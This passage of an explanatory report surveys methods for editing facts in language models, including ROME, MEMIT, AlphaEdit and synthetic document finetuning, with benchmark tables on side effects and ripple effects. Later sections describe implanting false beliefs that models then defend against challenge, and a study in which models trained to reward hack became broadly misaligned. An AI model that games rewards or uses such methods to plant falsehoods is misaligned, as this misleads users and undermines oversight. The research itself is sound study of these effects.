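A user who already has a possible answer can ask the model to check it. Davidson and colleagues give the example of two people who disagree about the score of a basketball game from 2013. GPT 5.4 produces the right score for such games about half the time. If it checks both people's scores, and its errors on the two checks are independent, it accepts only the right one 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4%, both 10%, and neither 17.6%. Checking is less useful after an update, when the model may accept both the old answer and the new one.

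The possibility of recovering old facts is more useful to developers, who can retrain the model on a sample of them and bring back others that are not in the sample. They first have to detect the loss by testing old facts at several points during finetuning and checking whether the model still recognises the answers it no longer gives.

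## Do methods that edit a single fact do less damage?

A single edit usually does much less damage to other facts than ordinary finetuning on the same statement. This advantage is smaller for facts about similar subjects, and with most methods it disappears after a few hundred or a few thousand successive edits. Some editing methods calculate the least disruptive change to the weights that will produce the new answer. Others leave the weights unchanged and store the new answer in a separate memory.

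### How ROME calculates an edit

Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) after their tracing experiment pointed to the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. A feed-forward part has two weight matrices. The first helps turn the incoming signal into a key, and the second, W, turns the key into a value. ROME changes only W, in a single layer. To move the World Meteorological Organization to Nairobi, it would take these steps:

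1. Run the model on the WMO's name after each of 50 short random texts. Record the input to W at the last token of the name and average the results to get the key, k\*.
2. Search for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Nairobi" when it replaces W's usual output at that token. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "The WMO is a", so that the model still treats the WMO as the same kind of thing.
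3. Change W so that it returns v\* when it receives k\*.

Many different changes to W would complete the last step. ROME chooses the one that causes the smallest total squared error on other keys:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C adds up kkᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it records which directions keys commonly use. Multiplying the new W by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by

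(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction measures overlap with the edited key, as in Hu and colleagues' formula. ROME minimizes the total error over all sampled keys, so it can still cause a large error on a few close neighbours.

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with finetuning on CounterFact, in which every edit is a false statement. The control questions are about other subjects that share the original answer, in this example other organisations in Geneva. The table gives the share of questions on which the model gave the desired answer a higher probability than the competing one.

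| Model | Method | New statement | Reworded | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | Finetuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | The same, with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J (6B) | None | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J (6B) | Finetuning one layer | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
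| GPT-J (6B) | The same, with limited weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-J (6B) | ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

ROME lowered the score for neighbouring subjects by 3 to 4 points, compared with 38 and 73 points for unrestricted finetuning. In GPT-J, finetuning with limited weight changes did about as little damage as ROME, but the model often failed to give the new answer when the wording changed. The test compares only two answers, so it misses some damage. For example, a model that now placed the WHO in Oslo would still pass if it gave Geneva a higher probability than Nairobi.

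### Editing many facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires W to return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT only penalizes the distance from it. This lets MEMIT balance all the new facts against the old ones in a single calculation:

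change in W = R Kᵀ (C₀ + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys of the new facts, and each column of R is the difference between the value W should return for a new fact's key and the value it currently returns. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of old keys, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000. A larger constant protects old facts better but makes new ones harder to insert.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J. The lowest layer makes a sixth of the required change, the next makes a fifth of what remains, and so on.

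The team then taught GPT-J 10,000 true facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset.

| Method | New facts correct | Reworded | Unrelated facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Finetuning with weight decay | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT, all at once | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

ROME, the safest method for one fact, did far more damage than finetuning when the team applied it 10,000 times.

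AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, adds a stronger safeguard. It multiplies the change by a projection matrix P, which removes every direction that a sample of stored keys uses. For any key k₀ in the sample, Pk₀ = 0, so

(W + change × P) k₀ = W k₀

The output for that key therefore stays exactly the same. This is guaranteed for a key outside the sample only if that key is a combination of sampled keys.

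The safeguard also makes some edits harder. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, derive a limit on how far an edit can move a value while leaving every protected key untouched:

size of the change in value ≤ B × size of the edited key × √(1 − d²)

Here B is the largest factor by which the weight change can stretch any vector, and d is the edited key's similarity to the closest protected key. The limit is 87% of its value at zero similarity when d is 0.5, and 31% when d is 0.95. To change the WMO's city without affecting a very similar agency, an editor must therefore make a larger change to the weights or a weaker edit.

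### Keeping edits outside the original weights

SERAC stores edited facts in a separate memory. A classifier decides whether a question concerns one of them, and if so, a second model answers it. Developers have to train both extra models, which *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) criticises as resource-intensive. GRACE stores pairs of internal activations, each made up of a key and a value. When a question produces activations that match a stored key, GRACE substitutes the paired value. WISE trains an additional set of weights on the edits and uses it for inputs that resemble them.

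These methods all have to identify which questions an edit concerns. Requiring a close match protects old facts but misses rewordings, while accepting a loose match can bring up the new answer in response to unrelated questions.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods with its own improved version of AlphaEdit, using 10,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time to Llama 3 8B.

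| Method | New facts | Reworded | Control facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 100% | 13.8% | 21.6% |
| WISE | 97.2% | 22.5% | 15.8% |
| Improved AlphaEdit | 92.5% | 71.4% | 20.8% |

The control scores are low because the test counts an answer only if the model ranks it above every alternative. Since SERAC and GRACE leave the weights unchanged, 21.6% is probably close to the unedited model's score. On that assumption, the improved AlphaEdit did little damage to the control facts, while WISE affected about a quarter of them. GRACE did no visible damage, but its edits rarely worked when the wording changed.

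### How an average can hide damage to neighbours

Suppose editing a fact about the WMO ruins 30 of the 50 known facts with the most similar keys and leaves 100,000 other facts intact. A test of 1,000 random facts would include 0.3 of the damaged ones on average, so it would probably find no damage. But a user who asks about similar agencies would get a wrong answer more than half the time.

Meng and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL include a real case of this kind. On zsRE, where the control is a single unrelated fact, as described earlier, finetuning lowered the model's accuracy only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact, it lowered the score for neighbouring subjects from 78.1% to 40.4%. But the edits also differed, because CounterFact uses false statements chosen to be hard to insert.

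One experiment edited GPT-2 XL to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. Before the edit, the model's output described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer. After an edit with MEND, which trains a separate network to predict weight changes, the output placed Millikan in medicine. After an edit with ROME, it still placed him in astronomy.

ROME also does damage in more demanding tests. Huang and colleagues edited GPT-J with five methods and measured how much the model forgot related facts that should have stayed the same.

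| Method | Nearby facts damaged |
|---|---|
| GLAME | 54.5% |
| MEMIT | 65.9% |
| ROME | 65.9% |
| PMET | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 71.2% |

These rates are far higher than ROME's small loss on CounterFact. One likely reason is that the nearby facts include other facts about the edited subject, such as a footballer's nationality after an edit to the player's team. The model also had to keep giving the right answer, not just assign it a higher probability than the new one. AlphaEdit did worst, so protecting a general sample of keys does not ensure that the model keeps the facts closest to an edit.

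Damage was more common when the nearby facts had keys similar to the edited fact's, and this pattern was clearest when the nearby facts were also close to one another. These are correlations, as Huang and colleagues note, but they are consistent with the overlap formula.

Their own method plans the changes for an edit and its neighbours together and rejects edits that look too risky. In Llama 3 8B, it scored 72.4% and 63.8% on two tests of preserved facts, compared with 55.7% and 41.4% for AlphaEdit. Rejecting edits accounted for only part of the gain, since the method still scored 66.5% and 57.2% when it accepted every request.

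Wang and colleagues found that editing a fact mainly affects other facts that the model represents internally in a similar way, even when a knowledge graph shows no link between them. They report that even the best existing method severely affected 16.5% of unrelated facts. A developer who checks only obviously related facts could therefore miss much of the harm.

### Several facts about one subject

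ROME has particular difficulty with two edits about the same subject. It reads the key at the end of the subject's name, before the model has processed the rest of the question. Edits to the WMO's city and to its secretary-general therefore start from the same key but calculate different values for it. If the developer applies them in turn, the second calculation includes no constraint to preserve the first edit. If MEMIT handles them together and gives them equal weight, the best compromise is midway between the two values, and the model may not produce either answer reliably. Existing facts about the WMO are at risk for the same reason.

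*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests sequences of 5 to 40 related edits and proposes a method, RoSE, for editing several facts about one subject. In Qwen2.5 7B, RoSE outperformed AlphaEdit, WISE and GRACE at every length, but its overall score after 40 edits was only 64.9%. In Llama 3.1 8B, its score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. These sequences are much shorter than those in most tests of repeated editing, so edits about one subject may cause problems after far fewer edits than edits about unrelated subjects do.

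### Collapse after many edits

Developers would have to edit a model repeatedly to keep it up to date. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested ROME and MEMIT over many successive edits. With both methods, the score for neighbouring facts fell steadily as the edits accumulated. MEMIT lost about a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME, and a single edit was less likely to make the model break down suddenly.

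Wang and colleagues compared the methods by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. After 50 edits to randomly chosen facts, ROME had increased perplexity on the most similar facts more than 600 times as much as finetuning a single layer had. After 200 edits, ROME's increase was about seven times as large as finetuning's. MEMIT changed perplexity very little in either case.

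MEMIT eventually fails too if it edits one fact at a time. Liu and colleagues used MEMIT and AlphaEdit to apply 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. With both methods, edit success and the model's ability to classify sentence sentiment had dropped sharply after 2,000 edits. Both measures stayed high when MEMIT made all 10,000 edits at once.

Their explanation is that changes to the weights pile up. They prove upper limits on how much the overall size of the edited weights can grow after t edits:

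| Facts included in each calculation | Limit on growth |
|---|---|
| The new fact and a sample of old keys | Proportional to t |
| The same, plus the keys of earlier edits | Proportional to 1 + log t |
| All edits so far, solved again from the original weights | Constant |

MEMIT, applied one fact at a time, belongs in the top row. AlphaEdit's usual form belongs in the middle row because it protects earlier edits but still adds each new change to weights that those edits have altered. The limits assume that keys and required changes stay within a fixed size. Near collapse, they exceed that size and the weights can grow much faster.

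The bottom row describes Liu and colleagues' remedy. They keep the original weights W₀ and two running sums:

A = (weighted sum of kkᵀ over old keys) + (sum of kkᵀ over all edits)

B = sum of (required change in value) × kᵀ over all edits

After each edit, the method sets W = W₀ + BA⁻¹. The result is the same as if all the facts had been added at once, provided that the edits in one layer don't alter the keys in the next. In practice, because of rounding, updating the previous W instead of recalculating from W₀ reduced success in Qwen3 8B after 10,000 edits from 91.3% to 81.2%.

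This is a large improvement on older methods, but it doesn't remove all side effects. The next table shows results for MEMIT with this remedy in Qwen3 8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| CounterFact edits | New facts | Reworded | Control facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

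Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, the MMLU score fell by about 3% in relative terms and the control score by 22%. A developer who monitored only MMLU would have missed most of the loss. On zsRE, where the controls are less closely related to the edits, the control score fell only from 38.2% to 37.2%.

Two other methods from 2026 cope with long sequences of edits. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts. In examples from Llama 3 8B after 20,000 zsRE edits, it still produced both earlier and recent edits correctly, while AlphaEdit and finetuning often gave broken text or had lost earlier edits. These are selected examples, so they don't give a failure rate. *EngramEdit* (2026) works on models with a separate lookup memory for short sequences of tokens, and changes only selected entries in that memory. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six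 general language tasks. Like MMLU, those tasks barely test the facts closest to each edit.

### Answers in ordinary use

Many editing tests also make it too easy for a method to succeed. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions from three standard question-answering datasets. Earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96%, but when the edited Llama 2 7B wrote its answers freely, the average success rate across six methods was 38.5%.

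A practice called teacher forcing explains part of the gap. The tester supplies the correct words so far before asking for each next token, so an early mistake can't cause later ones. Many tests also cut the output to the length of the correct answer. As a result, when the correct answer to one of the questions is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", an edited model that repeats the name over and over gets full marks.

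Yang and colleagues measured the effect of cutting off the output in Llama 3 8B, using another model to judge the answers. With task instructions in the prompt, letting the model stop naturally reduced ROME's success from 78.3% to 55.6% and MEMIT's from 70.4% to 52.9%. Without instructions, ROME's success fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. The scores overstate some of these failures, because a model that repeats the right name has still learned the fact, but other failures would mislead a user. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model began with the expected "April 1st" and then said it ended on April 2nd.

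Single edits did little harm to unrelated facts in these tests, but the results were much worse after 1,000 edits made one at a time. The table gives the share of edited questions the models answered correctly and the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same. FT-M is a form of finetuning designed for editing.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, new facts | Llama 2 7B, unrelated | Llama 3 8B, new facts | Llama 3 8B, unrelated |
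|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 53.1% | 7.2% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 1.5% | 100% | 2.2% | 100% |
| WISE | 19.5% | 18.4% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

Finetuning taught the most new facts, averaging 40.5% across these two models and Mistral 7B, compared with about 3% for the other methods. (The paper gives 9.3% for the others, but that average includes finetuning.) However, finetuning also destroyed nearly all the unrelated answers in Llama 3. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but hardly ever produced the new ones. Yang and colleagues tested neither AlphaEdit nor the 2026 remedy, and nobody has yet run their free-writing test on that remedy.

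The damage from finetuning depends heavily on how researchers run it. Liu and colleagues trained a new LoRA module for each fact and merged it into the model before training the next. After 300 edits, the model scored zero on both new facts and control facts. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) instead trained models on five successive batches of stories that introduced the new facts. Performance on earlier batches declined only modestly, and MMLU scores did not fall.

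## Do facts that follow from the new one change as they should?

Usually only some of the facts that follow from the new one change as they should. After an edit to its weights, a model often gives an outdated answer, a wrong answer or no answer to questions that depend on the new fact. Finetuning on many varied documents works much better, but it also works for false facts.

A good update changes the facts that follow from the new one and leaves other related facts as they were. In the example of the WMO's move to Nairobi, a model that changes nothing else will still give Swiss francs as the currency a visitor needs, while a model that changes too much may no longer correctly name the head of the agency. Both kinds of fact are often about the same subject, so similarity of topic is not enough to separate them.

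### Six questions about one edit

Cohen and colleagues built a test called RippleEdits, which measures both whether the facts that follow from an edit change and whether other facts stay the same. One of its edits gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and the test uses six kinds of question to check the effects.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | What should happen |
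|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | The answer now includes Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | The answer now includes Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | The answer now includes Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | The answer now includes Carminowe |
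| Preservation | Which other siblings does Prince have? | Tyka Nelson is still one |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The answer stays the same |

Half of the 4,000 edits are facts that had recently entered Wikidata. The rest are false statements about random or popular subjects. The team made these by replacing the true answer with another of the same type, such as naming London as the capital of France. They counted an edit only if the model had learned the new statement, and asked a question only if the model already knew the other facts needed to answer it. A wrong answer therefore shouldn't be due to a failed edit or missing background knowledge.

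The team tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, all of which change weights. Average scores, which combine easy and hard tests, ranged from 38% to 66% across models and sets of edits. For popular subjects, MEMIT averaged 49.6% in GPT-2 XL, but only because it scored 100% on both subject aliasing and preservation. It scored 45.2% and 21.2% on the two compositionality tests, 24.3% on relation specificity and 6.7% on logical generalization. The edited model got most of the consequences wrong, and it no longer correctly answered three quarters of the questions about the subject whose answers should have stayed the same.

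Models got the consequences of an edit right less often when the subject was well known. GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because a popular subject has more facts connected to it, so an edit requires more changes.

They also tried a method that does not change the model's weights. The prompt begins with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact and the question. The table shows results for the edits about random subjects.

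| Model | Method | Logical generalization | Relation specificity | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | ROME | 61.6% | 50.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | Fact in the prompt | 78.6% | 61.9% | 81.0% |
| Llama (7B) | ROME | 54.3% | 38.9% | 48.7% |
| Llama (7B) | Fact in the prompt | 71.1% | 69.6% | 82.5% |
| GPT-3 (175B) | Fact in the prompt | 69.0% | 100% | 90.3% |

Over all three sets of edits, the prompt beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and 29 points in Llama. It was better both at changing the answers that should change and at preserving the rest. But one sentence in the prompt still made Llama fail 30% of the relation-specificity questions, all of which it had answered correctly before, and it can't have lost those facts because its weights hadn't changed.

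The plain prompt is also weaker when a question takes several steps. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on MQuAKE, whose questions each require two to four linked facts. Vicuna 7B scored 20.6% with the plain prompt and 20.0% when the prompt also told it to think step by step. It scored 87.3% when the prompt included five worked examples, such as one that states "Ellie Kemper is a citizen of Croatia" and then names Croatia's head of state. That score is probably inflated, because the examples came from the same benchmark as the questions and a model passed if it got any one of three phrasings right. Still, the gap suggests that the model had the facts it needed but did not connect them without examples.

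### What the failed answers contain

Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failed answers for each combination of method and model into outdated answers, refusals and new errors, which affect a user differently.

| Model | Method | Old answer | No answer ("unknown") | Wrong or unrelated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-2 XL | Fact in the prompt | 32% | 27% | 41% |
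| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX | Fact in the prompt | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| Llama | ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| Llama | Fact in the prompt | 11% | 71% | 18% |

They conclude that in at least 68% of cases, editing introduces erroneous changes instead of making no change. The 68% is a share of failures, not of all answers, and it includes every case in which the model declined to answer. With ROME, 34 to 42% of failures were wrong or unrelated answers. If a model fails about half of all tests, as Llama did with ROME in the previous table, then very roughly one answer in six is a new error.

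The table also can't show whether missed consequences are more common than damage to other facts. An old answer counts as a failure only on questions whose answer should have changed, but the other two kinds of failure can occur on any question.

When the new fact was given in the prompt, most failures were refusals to answer, at least in the two larger models. This may help explain why GPT-3, despite its high averages, scored only 31.0% on logical generalization for popular subjects. In a sample of responses to such questions, GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of the time, compared with 28% for Llama. Refusing may be reasonable when the prompt says to "imagine" something, because the consequences can be taken as unknown.

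### Facts that share weights and facts that follow

A weight edit has no step that works out what the new fact implies, so related facts change correctly only if the edit happens to push them in the right direction. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* tests whether this depends on which weights the facts share, using GradSim, the cosine similarity between the gradients of the edited fact and the related fact.

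The experiments used ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, mainly with edits about popular subjects from RippleEdits. Measures of success included how much the edit raised the log-probability of the correct new answer to a related question, and how many of 50 sampled answers were correct. Success rose with GradSim (correlation up to 0.85). The results formed two clusters, which the paper attributes to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each, so 0.85 may overstate how well GradSim predicts success for a single fact.

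The errors are good evidence that the changes don't follow logic. After an edit that made the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar, so making one more likely also made the other more likely. When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the models often answered "Syria" too, and the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. In a bilingual model, an edit made in English or Chinese had little effect on questions in the other language, and GradSim was close to zero.

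The negation error comes from high similarity, although the paper summarises all three errors as cases of low similarity. A high GradSim therefore means that two facts are likely to change together, whether or not they should.

If so, facts that ought to stay the same should also change when their gradients are similar to the edit's. The paper found no significant correlation for such facts, but it measured changes with their sign, so rises and falls could have cancelled out. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured the size of each change regardless of direction. They applied five editing methods to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and for each model took 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and an unedited one from a collection of 11,427 facts. GradSim had a moderate rank correlation with the size of the change, between 0.31 and 0.69.

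The paper's own measure, CLaRE, did better, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.92. It measures a form of key overlap that the paper calls representational entanglement. The method runs two facts through the model up to the last layer thought to store facts, takes the internal representation of each at the end of the subject's name, and computes the cosine similarity between them. This is nearly three times as fast as comparing gradients and needs far less storage, so a developer could check thousands of facts before making an edit. In GPT-J, the statement that Kate Winslet is a British citizen scored above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts in the collection.

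Those correlations may be higher than a developer would see in practice, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of changes, which tends to raise a correlation. In a layer-by-layer analysis of the same pairs, the correlations for Llama 3 were only 0.62 to 0.71. Baser and colleagues also call any shift in an unedited fact a "ripple effect", so CLaRE predicts which facts will shift, not whether they will end up right. A fact that follows from an edit can have the same score as one that merely resembles the edit, so a developer can't tell from overlap alone which to protect.

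### Editing a fact together with its neighbours

Huang and colleagues also measured how many related facts changed when they should have, in the GPT-J experiment that measured damage to nearby facts. The five methods changed 58 to 68% of them. Methods that changed more of these facts did not always do more damage. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph, changed the most (68.2%) and did the least damage, while AlphaEdit changed nearly as many (66.8%) and did the most.

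Related facts changed correctly most often when their keys were moderately close to the edited fact's key. When the keys were very close but the new answers differed, the success rate could fall. This may be because one change to the weights has to map two almost identical keys to different values, such as "Nairobi" for the WMO's city and "Kenya" for its country.

Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization, therefore chooses the new values for an edit and its consequences together. It first uses logical rules and a language model to list facts that should change and facts that should not. It then looks for a value v for each fact that should change, by minimizing

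sum of −log P(new answer | v) + 1.2 × sum of (1 + d) × ‖v − Wk‖² + 0.9 × sum over pairs of s × ‖v − v′‖²

The first term favors values that produce the right new answers. The second keeps each value close to Wk, the value the model returns now, and does so more strongly when the fact's key is similar to a protected fact's key (d is the highest such similarity). The third discourages very different values for two facts with similar keys, because s grows as the keys get closer. If the resulting values still don't produce the right answers, the method rejects the edit.

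The team applied 839 RippleEdits edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of ten.

| Method | The edit itself | Logical generalization | Reasoning | Subject aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3% | 53.8% | 37.3% | 58.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 43.2% | 62.6% |
| Joint method, accepting every edit | 98.9% | 66.4% | 52.5% | 67.7% |
| Joint method | 96.2% | 72.1% | 58.2% | 73.3% |

It also preserved more of the other facts, as the previous section described. Removing the third term lowered the scores for consequences by about 11 points each, and removing the second lowered the scores for preserved facts by 16 and 19 points. The third term therefore mainly improves consequences and the second mainly improves preservation, and a method can improve both at once.

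However, all the methods in the table received the list of neighbouring facts along with each edit, so the developer supplied many of the consequences and the model did not have to infer them. The scores therefore don't quite measure the ability that Cohen and colleagues set out to test. Supplying a list is practical for the WMO's country and currency, but less so for consequences that nobody thinks to list. Even with the list, the best score on reasoning was 58.2%.

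### Facts that behave like genuine knowledge

Synthetic document finetuning also trains the model on a new fact's consequences, but through thousands of documents instead of a list. Slocum and colleagues tested how much a model then treats the new fact like one it learned in pretraining. They call this belief depth and measure it in three ways. One of their false facts, that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, can illustrate all three.

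- Generality is whether the model uses the fact when a task only indirectly involves it. They asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget.
- Robustness is whether the model keeps to the fact under pressure. They told the model that its finetuning had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.
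- Internal representation is whether a truth probe, of the kind described earlier, classifies the new claim as true.

They used 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility. The most plausible were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Next were false versions of earlier events, then subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane), and finally blatant ones (gravity follows an inverse cube law). To teach each one, they compared synthetic documents, AlphaEdit and the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B.

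Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on generality. The models used the false fact in practical tasks and in estimates several steps away from it, except when it was blatantly false. A model taught the wrong law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often teaching the model one part of the false story without the rest.

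The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because its edits take the form of a short subject and a short answer. The researchers had to split a description several paragraphs long into single statements, and many of these were still too complicated. Adding more rewordings of each statement did not consistently help. The result is better evidence about teaching a connected story than about changing one isolated fact.

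Prompted models often gave up the false fact when challenged, while models trained on documents usually kept it. A model told to pretend that the fact was true answered direct questions well, but did badly once it was also told to examine its reasoning. The document-trained models therefore seem to be doing more than pretending. The researchers also gave a finetuned reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically about six of the false facts, and the extra reasoning made no consistent difference. In one case the model wrote that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

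Variety in the training documents seems to matter most for whether a model learns the consequences of a new fact. The team generated 40,000 documents each time but varied the number of different prompts they used. More variety hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved the model's use of the fact in indirect tasks. A developer who tests a finetuned model only by asking for the new fact could therefore miss that the model has learned little of what follows from it.

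These results don't seem to be limited to small models. In tests with six of the false facts on open models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models accepted the facts at least as strongly as the smaller ones did.

A later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, shows that training can also make facts in a prompt work more like finetuned ones. It trained Qwen3-8B on documents that were each preceded by a statement of the fact they were based on, then put new false facts in the prompt. Before training, the model acted on such a fact without citing the prompt in 9% of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On several kinds of fact, the trained model also drew consequences nearly as often as models finetuned on that fact, but it held its position less firmly when a user pushed back. In a 27-billion-parameter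 model, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt stayed at or below 20%, so the method may work less well on larger models.

### Where implanted facts stay brittle

Facts that contradict basic knowledge are much less stable. Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false law of gravity. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It had kept both the true law and the false one, and which it used depended on the question. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues' models accepted both an old answer and its replacement.

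The probability of the false answer before training predicted success fairly well, explaining about 60% of the variation on most measures. The team's stricter probes, like those described earlier, missed only the most plausible falsehoods. These were all the ones about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The probes may have detected something other than disbelief, such as the unusual number of words expressing surprise in the synthetic documents.

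A model can also endorse a claim that doesn't shape its later behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. The model then described reward hacking favourably, but when further training taught it to reward hack, it still became broadly misaligned, meaning it behaved badly in areas unrelated to that training. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can predictably steer a model by adding new associations, but work poorly and unpredictably when they have to override old ones. Their experiment concerned attitudes, not facts, but it suggests that a correction such as the WMO's move may be harder to integrate than a fact about an agency the model has never heard of.

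### Side effects on what the model treats as real

Documents that teach a model to accept one invented thing as real can make it accept others. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this reality drift. They trained models on synthetic documents meant to give the models hidden habits, such as promoting themselves. The documents mentioned invented companies and products. They then asked the models whether things the documents never mentioned were real or fictional.

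Before training, the average probability of being real that Qwen3-14B assigned was 87 percentage points higher for real things than for made-up ones. After training, the gap was 31 points. In Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 78 to 23 points. The probability Qwen assigned to the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, being real rose from 3% to 53%.

Marking the start of every document, as Slocum and colleagues did, removed much of the drift, lowering the average probability for made-up things from 59% to 28%, but the models also showed the intended habits less strongly. Nutter and colleagues propose training the update on the raw pretrained model, then adding the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. With five false facts in Qwen3-14B, this avoided 73% of the drift on made-up things, although the model accepted the false facts somewhat less strongly (82% compared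 with 93%). *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found the same kind of drift in models finetuned on single false facts, but their scores on three standard benchmarks hardly changed, so ordinary capability tests would miss the drift.

### When the new fact is false

If the WMO really had moved, a developer would want the model to use the new location in travel advice, budgets and maps, and to stick to it when a user with an old guidebook objects. The methods that come closest to achieving this have the same effect when the new fact is false.

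A shallow falsehood is easier to catch because the model contradicts itself. A careful user may notice that it places the WMO in Nairobi but recommends Swiss francs. After a deeper update, the related answers agree with the false one, so asking more questions is less likely to expose it. Asking the model to reconsider doesn't help much either. Some of the models that Slocum and colleagues trained argued against an opponent who defended the truth, citing details from the invented documents.

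Models can also add false details. In one example from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the prompt gave Llama 3.1 8B an invented economic theorem that central banks must raise interest rates when prices are falling. Asked for talking points for an interview with a central banker, the model made up a history for the theorem, including that an official handbook adopted it in 1931 and that the US Federal Reserve tested it successfully in 1937. It then presented the theorem as a central principle of monetary policy. None of this history was in the prompt, so removing the sentence that states the theorem from the talking points would still leave several false ones.

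## How does this compare with schema-based false memory in people?

In schema-based false memory, older knowledge distorts the memory of something new, whereas the damage that finetuning does to older facts mostly runs in the opposite direction. A schema is a person's organised general knowledge of a kind of thing or situation, such as what an office usually contains. When finetuning makes a model put Milan in Greece, a new fact has distorted older knowledge. The nearest human match is retroactive interference, in which later learning harms an earlier memory.

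Some model errors look like schema errors. The model that made up a history for an invented economic theorem filled a gap with details typical of real theorems. People also fill gaps this way, and psychologists have studied it for almost a century.

### Expected details that were never there

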